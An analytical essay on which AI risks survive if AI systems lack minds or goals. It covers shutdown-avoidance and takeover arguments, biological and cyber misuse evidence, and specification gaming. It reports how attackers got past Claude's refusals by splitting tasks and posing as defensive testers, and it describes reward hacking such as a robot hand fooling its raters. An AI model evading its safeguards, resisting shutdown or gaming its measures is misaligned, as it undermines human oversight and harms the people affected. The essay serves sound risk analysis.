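# AI risks that remain if AI systems have no minds, goals or agency

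## What deflationary views deny, and how to test a risk argument against them

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including harm from which humanity would never recover, often describe AI systems in psychological terms. They say that a system "wants" to finish its task, "knows" that it is being tested, or "tries" to get round a rule. Many philosophers, linguists and computer scientists hold that such words are false of present AI systems, or true only as figures of speech. Some of them conclude that fears of an AI catastrophe rest on a mistake about what these machines are. That conclusion may hold for some routes to catastrophe and fail for others. If a terrorist uses a program to help design a virus, the danger is the same whether or not the program has beliefs. A scenario in which an AI system seizes control of a country's infrastructure is a harder case,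 because people usually describe the system as having aims of its own.

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, to make it a helpful assistant. Products sold as "AI agents" are usually LLMs inside software that lets them use tools, keep notes and carry out many steps without a person approving each one.

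On a deflationary view, attributions of mental states, goals or agency to AI systems are false or only figures of speech. On an inflationary view, at least some of them are literally true. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinction for LLMs in *Deflating Deflationism*, and they warn that few people are deflationists about everything. Most critics dispute only one capacity, such as understanding.

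An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Misuse is harm that people intentionally use AI to cause. An accident is unintended harm from a fault, a bad design or an unforeseen interaction. In a takeover, AI systems rather than people come to control what happens to humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential outcomes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and note that permanently disempowered people could still be alive and materially well off. They also insist that evidence of severe disruption is much weaker than evidence of a permanent loss, which matters when an argument moves quickly from one to the other.

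### Four denials

The mildest deflationary view denies only that AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have experiences of any kind. The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that depends on the causal powers of the physical mechanism, and that running a program is not enough to produce it. Many people who reject his reasons agree that current machines are not conscious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, while 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. That survey predates ChatGPT, but a later survey of AI researchers, also cited in the paper, found a median credence of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024.

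People worried about AI can accept all of this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the public debate about AI risk into chains of argument, and one pessimist chain opens with the premise that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious. A lack of consciousness also doesn't obviously rule out beliefs and goals. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) that psychologists routinely discuss unconscious perception, attitudes and motives. Searle is an exception because he made consciousness a condition of any genuine mental content, so on his view a system without consciousness has no genuine beliefs or goals either.

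A stronger deflationary view denies that LLMs understand language. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system exposed only to the form of language has no access to its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. A year later, Bender and other colleagues coined the label "stochastic parrot". The label concerns the relation to meaning, and it is consistent with a good deal of learned structure inside the model. Readers often take the argument and the label to mean that LLMs can't do much, which Freire and colleagues call a misreading.

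A still stronger view denies that AI systems have beliefs, desires or intentions. According to Freire and colleagues, Goddu and other cognitive scientists hold that LLMs have no genuine beliefs and know nothing in the human sense. A milder view keeps words like "belief" and "desire" but treats them as a useful fiction. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that a chatbot that writes about its wish to survive is playing a character, with no entity behind the words that has an agenda. More precisely, on their account, the program simulates several possible characters at once, and the human text it learned from contains many characters who want to survive.

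In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) regrets some of his earlier wording and rejects the reading of it on which LLM-based systems are "just" token predictors that cannot have beliefs. A stronger position, which Shevlin calls "mere roleplay", is that mental descriptions of LLMs are useful but literally false. Shevlin argues that we can predict a stage character's behaviour by thinking about her motives because a real actor, with real intentions, is working out what she would do. If there is no actor behind an LLM's character, something else has to explain why such predictions succeed. The obvious candidate is the training text, from which a model could combine familiar patterns of human behaviour with no author in charge. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted between voices and personalities. It fits current assistants less well, because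 developers have trained them into one fairly stable persona.

Finally, some deny that AI systems are agents at all. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets three conditions for autonomous agency, drawn from theories that tie mind to a living body. An agent must be the product of its own activity, as a self-maintaining organism is. It must generate its own norms or goals, and it must be the origin and sustained source of its interactions with its surroundings. The paper argues that LLMs fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and describes an LLM as "a library-that-talks". *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. It argues that a model's outputs are drawn at random from a probability distribution, and that such a draw is neither a choice nor a commitment that anyone could hold the model to.

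Whether this last denial rules out dangerous machine goals depends largely on what "agency" means. Barandiaran and Almendros mean something that an animal has and a chess program lacks, while Keshet means whatever makes a creature morally responsible. Other philosophers require far less. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a target state, and by that standard many AI systems already count as agents. Someone could consistently hold that an AI system is an agent in this thin sense but not in Barandiaran and Almendros's. Freire and colleagues offer "agentic tool" as a middle term for a system that pursues specified goals with some operational independence, while its objectives still come from people.

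### Two ways to debunk a machine mind

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we should provisionally assume that a chatbot which answers questions, reasons and makes jokes has a mind, just as someone who had exchanged letters with a stranger for years would rightly assume that the stranger had one. A deflationist must then give a reason to drop that assumption. Grzankowski and colleagues examine two strategies for doing so.

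The robustness strategy uses a model's failures as evidence against its having a capacity. If a student did well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scored at chance on everybody else's, the tutor would begin to suspect memorised answers. Similarly, an LLM that has some capacity should perform well on any task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one of those tasks, our confidence that it has the capacity should drop, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

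Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of inference but dispute how much it can show. A failure may have some other cause. LLMs notoriously miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three chunks ("str", "aw", "berry"), without access to the separate letters, which makes the error more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also have odd, predictable lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two and fail to notice that it was Noah, but this doesn't show that humans can't reason about the Bible. Testers must also decide how different a question must be from the training data to count as new, and how closely a machine's performance must match ours to count as the same capacity. The second decision depends on a theory of that capacity, which we mostly don't have. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that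 a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would still count against a mind, though isolated blunders don't.

The etiological strategy (etiology is the study of causes) uses the causes of a model's behaviour to argue against attributing a mind to it. The argument takes two main forms. The first is that a mind isn't needed to explain the behaviour. For example, the model learned to predict text that contains people's reports of their feelings, so we don't need feelings to explain why it produces such reports. The second is that the causes rule out a mind, for example because meaning requires a history of communicating with others and the model has no such history. Either form can appeal to the training or to the mechanism ("it's only multiplying matrices"), which gives four kinds of argument.

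The superfluity arguments work only if the causal explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and is also the better of the two. Both conditions are harder to meet than they look. Neurons explain human behaviour, but most people don't conclude that humans have no beliefs. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so learning to predict tokens doesn't rule out learning arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues also object that explanations such as "matrix multiplication" fit every possible output equally well and therefore predict none of them. Against the exclusion arguments, they reply that the deflationist has to prove a negative, for example that nothing in the training led the model to represent what its readers think, and has to rely on contested claims about what minds require, such as a body.

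They concede that for consciousness, the training explanation does compete with the mental one, because a model that learned from human writing would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any. Shevlin makes the same point about self-reports in general, citing a case in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine business in its offices. Claude announced that it would deliver the goods in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie. A chatbot's statement that it wants to go on existing is about as reliable as that announcement.

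Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism". They allow us to attribute beliefs and desires to LLMs in a lean sense, as internal states with the right content and causal role, but advise much more caution about consciousness. A deflationist can fairly reply that this sets the bar for belief so low that the conclusion is mostly a matter of wording. They answer that the lean state is a real mental kind, even if human belief involves a good deal more. Their case is mainly defensive, since it shows that two popular arguments fail to rule out machine minds but does not establish that machines have them. Cappelen and Dever make a full positive case in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They hold that sophisticated LLMs have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, and that we should start from what the systems visibly do rather than from the computational details.

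Some deflationary talk is too thin to count as either strategy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined "justaism" for the habit of dismissing LLMs as "just" one thing or another. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, single out two versions, that an LLM is just a next-token predictor and that it is just a machine. They parody the first by noting that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same logic we are "just next-child producers". Both claims wrongly assume that a simple objective can only produce a simple system. They add that the next-token description is often out of date, since developers now put most LLMs through several further stages of training. They reply to the second version that scientists once reserved emotion and self-awareness for humans too, and then found good reasons to extend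 them to other animals. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that anyone content with "just a token predictor" needs a reason not to reduce the LLM further, to "just a number cruncher".

Hussain and colleagues exempt Searle, and Bender and Koller, from the charge of justaism, because those writers name the capacity they think is missing and give reasons for thinking so. The paper also makes no positive case for LLM cognition. The charge therefore refutes only a slogan, not the four denials set out above.

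### Minds and capability

Hussain and colleagues remark in their conclusion that a system affects the world mostly through how it behaves. This is the most important point in their paper for the study of risk. A system's capability is what it can get done, regardless of what goes on inside it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether computers think to asking whether submarines swim. A navy facing hostile submarines would want to know their speed, range and armament, whether or not their movement counts as swimming.

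Deflation about minds and deflation about capability are therefore separate positions. Barandiaran and Almendros hold the first without the second. They deny that LLMs have autonomous agency, but they also criticise an argument common among their fellow sceptics. According to that argument, there is no intelligence behind the hype and the risks come from people who believe it, so most of the risks should fade once everybody treats these systems as the stupid machines they are. Barandiaran and Almendros think this disregards what the systems can do, both to endanger society and to benefit it. The opposite combination is also possible. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that, on a coarse enough theory of belief, even a chess computer has beliefs, yet no one considers chess computers dangerous.

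Confusion arises when a speaker switches between claims about capability and claims about minds. "It can't plan" is a claim about capability that a test can refute, possibly within months. "It doesn't really plan", said of a system that has just carried out a forty-step plan, is a claim about minds, and no test result will refute it. A critic who starts with the second claim and ends by reassuring the public has changed the subject. Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they take a high score as proof of comprehension, and Freire and colleagues are right to object that better performance may only strengthen the illusion of a mind.

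The evidence of brittleness used in the robustness strategy bears directly on risk, because brittleness limits what a system can do. A system that fails when someone rewords the question may or may not lack a mind, but it is less useful for designing weapons or running a power grid unattended. The philosophers' dispute over competence and performance matters much less to this assessment of risk.

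### Rewriting an argument without mental words

If a system can be capable without having a mind, we can test how much a risk argument depends on the system having one. We write out the argument's steps and replace every mental word (want, know, believe, try, decide, deceive, fear) with a description of what the system does, in what circumstances and how often, or of what people do with it. Then we check whether each step still follows.

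Most of the test consists of replacing "goals" with "goal-like behaviour", which means a stable tendency to bring about an outcome by varying the means when obstacles arise. The term makes no claim about a mind behind the behaviour. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) defines agency in nearly this way, as the degree to which a system robustly adapts its behaviour, across a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. He allows us to call a system an agent insofar as it acts *as if* it had beliefs and goals.

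Many researchers already say that they use mental words only to describe behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for example, explains in a note that when an AI agent "believed" it had deleted a secret, or "refused" an instruction, the words refer strictly to observable behaviour and to what the agent reported about itself. Such a note implies that the mental words could be replaced with descriptions of behaviour. Replacing them is still worthwhile, because readers draw inferences from mental words without noticing.

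The usual argument that an AI system wants to avoid being shut down is a small part of the power-seeking argument, according to which almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running and gain resources.

| As people usually put it | Without mental words |
|---|---|
| The system wants to finish its task. | Over many runs the system completes its task, and when one means fails it switches to another. |
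| It knows that a shutdown would stop it. | Its actions vary with whether its inputs indicate a shutdown before the task is complete. |
| So it wants to avoid being shut down. | So, where it has a way to delay or prevent the shutdown, it tends to use it. |
| So it will resist the people in charge. | If its permissions reach that far and nobody steps in soon enough, the shutdown fails. |

The rewritten version is still an argument and doesn't mention a mind, but its third step is weaker than the original's. A person who wants something generally wants the means to it, so in the left-hand column the third step seems to follow at once. In the right-hand column it needs the extra premise that the system's tendency to work round obstacles is broad enough to include shutdown. A chess program, for example, changes its plan when its opponent blocks it but does nothing to stop someone unplugging the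 computer. Sienicki and Sienicki are rightly cautious on this point. They say continued operation could acquire instrumental value for a system even when it is not part of the final goal, but whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, and it does not follow that every capable AI must resist intervention. One of the chains of argument in *Why They Disagree* also treats self-preservation as a matter of design rather than an inevitable instinct.

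An argument can come out of the rewriting in three ways, and small changes to the shutdown example produce all of them.

The argument in the table describes an agency-dependent scenario, a route to catastrophe that requires goal-like behaviour from the machine. If the system has no stable tendency to behave that way, catastrophe cannot happen by this route. Whether it has that tendency is a fact about its behaviour.

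Suppose a hospital network relies so heavily on an AI system that switching it off would kill patients. The managers leave it running even after they learn that it makes dangerous mistakes. Here too the system stays on, but it does nothing to prevent its own shutdown, and a spreadsheet could be in the same position. This scenario is agency-independent, meaning that it requires no goal-like behaviour from the machine.

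Lastly, the claim that switching the system off would be cruel is mind-dependent, meaning that it fails unless the system really has mental states, however it behaves. It can't be restated as a claim about behaviour. Other claims are easily mistaken for mind-dependent ones. "We can keep it in line by threatening to switch it off" sounds just as psychological, but it requires only that the system's outputs change when people make threats.

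The role-play view is a good test of the method because it was designed to make this kind of sentence less alarming. If Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds are right, a chatbot that pleads for its life is playing a character. That may settle the matter if the chatbot can only produce text. But if it is connected to software that runs its commands, the software also runs the commands it writes in character, and the safety question is whether it keeps playing the role after the first obstacle or starts doing something else. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds also cite a finding that some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. They rightly don't take that desire literally, but someone deciding which permissions to give the model would still want to know about the finding.

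A committed deflationist may object that the phrase "goal-like behaviour" reintroduces the goals that the rewriting was supposed to remove. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the basic error about AI agents is to take a coherent sequence of actions as evidence of goals inside the system. It describes what such systems do as "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", within objectives and stopping conditions that humans have set. But the rewritten argument makes no claim about internal goals. It requires only unsupervised execution that includes finding another way when the first is blocked. The claim that humans set the stopping conditions does challenge the argument, because it implies that those conditions hold. Engineers can check whether they do for a particular system with particular permissions.

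Defenders of inflationary views object that removing words like "wants" from a risk argument throws away information. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we often predict a chess program best by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen, and no one could play against it by thinking about circuits. That is true, and people who work with AI agents will probably keep talking this way. But Dennett also held that talking this way doesn't commit us to any claim about what the program really is. We can therefore use his vocabulary to make predictions, but a risk argument must still hold without it.

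## People who use AI to do harm

Misuse is the easiest kind of AI catastrophe to describe without attributing a mind to the machine, because the intentions belong to people. A terrorist who gets a program's help with a virus supplies the aim and the plan himself, and the program only has to give useful answers. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The more immediate worry is that AI makes it easier for people to act on malicious intentions.

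Criminals can use AI, but it is less clear whether people using it could cause an existential catastrophe, or how much AI adds to what they could do without it.

### A paperclip maximiser with a human planner

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of AI takeover concerns systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They plan, choosing actions by their predicted consequences. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models of the world represent fairly accurately the effects of gaining or losing power. The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

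In a human-directed version of the story, the AI system is superb at whatever someone sets it to do, but it has no awareness and makes no plans of its own. An ambitious person does the planning. He writes step-by-step plans that exploit the system's abilities, guides it through decisions that need strategic judgement, hides it from anyone who might interfere, and deploys it more widely as his power grows. Everybody else ends up dead or permanently powerless. The planning and awareness must exist somewhere in the combination of person and machine, but the victims are no better off if only the person has them.

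A more realistic version replaces the paperclip magnate with an intelligence agency. Its officers decide when to act and when to stay hidden, while the system infiltrates foreign networks and manipulates what people read. Stuxnet, the program the United States used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a small precedent. People spent years planning that operation, and the program had no agency of its own.

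Proponents of this argument call such a machine a "planning zombie", after David Chalmers's philosophical zombies, which behave like conscious people but have no experiences. The name is slightly misleading, because a planning zombie lacks an ability and so needs a human partner, whereas Chalmers's zombies can plan as well as anyone. The argument is therefore about machines with uneven capabilities, and it applies whether or not those machines are conscious.

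One objection is that this is the ordinary problem of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Proponents reply that AI is unusually broad, since one system could help with research, hacking and propaganda. They add that a finished system costs almost nothing to copy and that AI can keep improving. The point about copying seems strongest to me, because it explains why controls on nuclear material are a poor model for controlling software. But the objection could be right without the danger being any smaller, since nuclear weapons are also an ordinary dual-use problem.

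Another objection is that the person and the machine together form an agent with all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the argument has only moved the agency elsewhere. Proponents answer that its location matters in practice, because police and regulators know how to deal with people, a person directing a machine leaves traces that others can observe, and human attention limits how many systems one person can direct. This last difference makes misuse less dangerous than an autonomous system would be. Proponents don't need any of these differences to answer a deflationist, though, who can accept that the pair is an agent because one of the two is human.

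A more serious objection is that humanity might recover from an engineered epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks, however terrible. Proponents reply that if one person and a few collaborators held all the power, everyone else would have lost the ability to shape the future, and the ruler might eventually find it convenient to kill them. That is true in their scenario, but the scenario assumes that the ruler succeeds and that his rule lasts. It doesn't show that more likely kinds of misuse would lead there. To show that the harm would be permanent, proponents would need to explain either how a pathogen could be bad enough to prevent recovery or how insiders could seize power and keep it.

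### A simple model

For attacks that people rarely attempt, a short formula helps to locate AI's contribution:

expected successes a year = number of people able to try × yearly chance that any one of them tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and estimate nothing.

| Illustrative case | People able to try | Yearly chance that one tries | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
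|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 skilled | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.002 (one in 500 years) |
| AI lets less skilled people try | 10,000 skilled, 40,000 less skilled | 1 in 100,000 | 2% and 0.5% | 0.004 (one in 250 years) |
| AI also triples the skilled group's success | as above | 1 in 100,000 | 6% and 0.5% | 0.008 (one in 125 years) |
| Other defences then stop three successes in four | as above | 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% and 0.125% | 0.002 (one in 500 years) |

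In the second row, the number of people able to try grows fivefold, but the expected successes only double because the newcomers are less skilled. Helping people who are already competent can matter more than enabling many beginners. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London makes a similar point about biological weapons in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian. She says that for organisations that already have laboratories and scientists, AI amplifies existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it.

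In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects some effect on the first term, because AI agents may reduce the expertise that people need to choose and run specialised biological software. The middle term is mostly about motive, and there is little evidence on it. More people might attempt an attack if it were easier, though a higher chance of being caught might deter them.

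The formula counts successes without weighting them by severity. It also assumes one attempt per person, which is reasonable for a biological attack but not for online fraud, where one person can make many attempts.

### Biology

The best evidence on whether AI makes an attempt more likely to succeed comes from a trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading LLMs from mid-2025, with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks and without an instructor, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%),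 compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect from the models. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The LLM group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, they devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a slightly negative one, but makes a very large benefit unlikely for those models and users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

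The effect was much larger on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the LLMs could produce.

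One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people can't learn from text. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that this explains only part of it. The paper re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task that began with a decision made at the computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the LLM group had got this decision right and that only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. In fact, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so up to 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, rather than 21%. Bad advice from the models explained many of the failures. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, in which case the higher figure partly reflects their ability. Still, the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes, and hands-on skill now looks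 like a weaker barrier than the trial's original result implied.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection ran a small paper exercise, with no laboratory work, to test whether its model Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, did. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but the evidence is too weak to support that. The report itself mentions the tiny sample and an outlier, which are reasons to call the result inconclusive. The exercise also tested whether one model helped more than the other, not whether either helped at all.

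*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work. According to Digi24, some of the scientists found ways around the restrictions after the system blocked their first requests. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases don't show that anyone intended an attack.

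In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how much the danger of an outbreak would rise if AI gave better help with laboratory work. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. Among those who answered again after learning the result of a trial of whether LLMs help novices with this work, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median would be 0.7% if a repeat trial found that LLMs made novices five times as successful.

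In the simple model, multiplying every attacker's chance of success by five multiplies the expected number of successes by five. The forecasters expected the risk only to roughly double, which makes sense because their question also covered laboratory accidents, and because a novice who can do the bench work still has to get the materials and release the result. A separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters about stronger capabilities, including a model that matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic causing 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. These are opinions about rare events, and estimates that start this low could be far off.

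### Espionage and persuasion

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. They got past the model's refusals by splitting the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The system also produced false information, including login details that didn't work.

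The figures come from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders can't easily check them. If they are roughly right, they weaken the reassurance above that human attention limits how many machines a person can direct, because one person could still run many campaigns if each needs only a few decisions. The formula's assumption of one attempt per person also fails here, since AI can multiply the attempts that a single group makes.

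The supply of skilled persuaders used to limit fraud and propaganda in a similar way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, totalling 18,978 text conversations. In one, AI systems and 56 elite debaters tried to change people's opinions on British policy questions. The debaters chose the topics and had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and the fundraisers raised them by just under 7 pence.

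The length and speed of the AI's replies can explain its advantage without assuming that it understood its audience. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching, disappeared. The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did.

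When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. The original conversations were with paid volunteers and lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a propagandist would struggle to get that much of a stranger's attention. This is good evidence that AI makes influence cheaper, but not nearly enough to show that anyone could talk a society into catastrophe.

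### Defences outside the model

If people supply the harmful aim, defenders can try to stop the model from helping them or stop the attack at a later stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for stopping it later. Whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model usually lacks. An attacker who wants to steal an employee's password needs public information about her and a friendly email, and a marketing department needs the same things. Only the attacker's own code connects the steps, so to block the attack the model would have to refuse these requests from everyone, which would make it useless. The better defences are email filters, safer browsers and trained staff. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict purchases of materials and have suppliers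 screen orders.

The evidence on refusals mostly supports them. The spies in the Anthropic case split up the work in this way. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

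But Anthropic discovered the spying by monitoring how people used its service. Such monitoring is separate from both the model's refusals and the victim's defences, and it works only while the model stays on the developer's computers. It does not fit easily into Narayanan and Kapoor's division between the model and everything downstream.

Speed is a further problem, and Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory makes it worse. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools. A hospital faces that delay when it tries to improve its defences, but they concede in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker doesn't. Software defenders have real advantages, since they can use the same tools to find and repair flaws in their own systems first, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders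 absorbed earlier generations of automated bug-finding in this way. They also admit that the transition was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now, and that governments have underinvested in this kind of resilience. They think restricting access to models gives defenders a few months at most, though even that could help if defenders use the time.

The claim is weakest for pathogens. A company can survive a phishing email that gets past its filter, and engineers can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Nobody can do that for human bodies, and one successful attack with a contagious agent could be enough to cause a disaster. Screening of DNA orders therefore has to be far more reliable than an email filter, and it is not yet that reliable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents outperformed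 the median expert in tests that probed weaknesses in this screening. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew only tempered praise from experts, according to a headline from Science in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The United Kingdom is putting £100 million of public money into an AI Biosecurity Lab, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports, though part of the lab's job is to speed up medical research.

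Guerra's team recommends putting obstacles at every stage, including stronger model safeguards, controlled access, screening, early detection and a rapid response. The experts in the forecasting survey seem to agree. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of that study, reports that their estimates fell back close to the original level when they assumed measures that included both mandatory screening and model safeguards. The result doesn't show how much each contributed. If someone removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, only screening and the other downstream defences would remain.

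Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it excludes some of the people best placed to use AI to do harm. A state with its own laboratories, for example, doesn't need to order DNA from a company that screens its customers.

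## Optimising the wrong measure

AI systems can do harm that nobody intends, even when they work exactly as built, because their designers may have trained or told them to maximise the wrong measure. In what is called specification gaming, a system scores well on that measure without doing what its designers wanted.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for getting round it, and the researchers assumed that a boat that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, training produced a boat that circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared.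 Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

### How gaming arises

People want something that is hard to measure, such as a well-driven race, and use a number as a substitute. A selection process then keeps whatever scores highly. Some of what it keeps scores highly for reasons unrelated to what people wanted, and that share can grow as selection becomes stricter.

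In this account, only the people want anything. The boat program could learn to circle without any concept of a race or a loophole, because circling earned more points than racing and the training strengthened whatever earned points. Wahi (2026) makes the general point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing in the system represents those mistakes.

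The process doesn't require learning. In "best-of-n" selection, a language model writes, say, a hundred answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees the one with the top score. If the scorer overrates long answers, the user will tend to get long answers, even though the model hasn't changed. Revising a model's instructions can have a similar effect. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a model's pass rate on an automated judge's test of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the model was no more precise at its actual job of finding defects.

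*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of AI systems meeting a stated objective without doing what was intended, and traces them to mistakes in how people specified the task rather than flaws in the learning algorithm. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The paper notes that the same ability to find unexpected solutions produced a celebrated winning move by the Go program AlphaGo, and that a better algorithm may find an intricate wrong solution that a poorer one would have missed. Gaming can therefore get worse as systems become more capable, whether or not they develop anything like a mind.

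A system can optimise the wrong measure without having a mind, although the words used to describe such cases often suggest one. Krakovna and colleagues write that a simulated robot hand "learned to fool" the people rating it by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which looked like a grasp on film. The raters approved, and the training strengthened the movements that had led to their approval. Someone who denies that the hand could fool anybody can still accept this account of the training.

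### What a high score is worth

A simple model shows how far a score can mislead. Suppose that the measure equals the true value plus an error, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. Then

expected true value at score p = p × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

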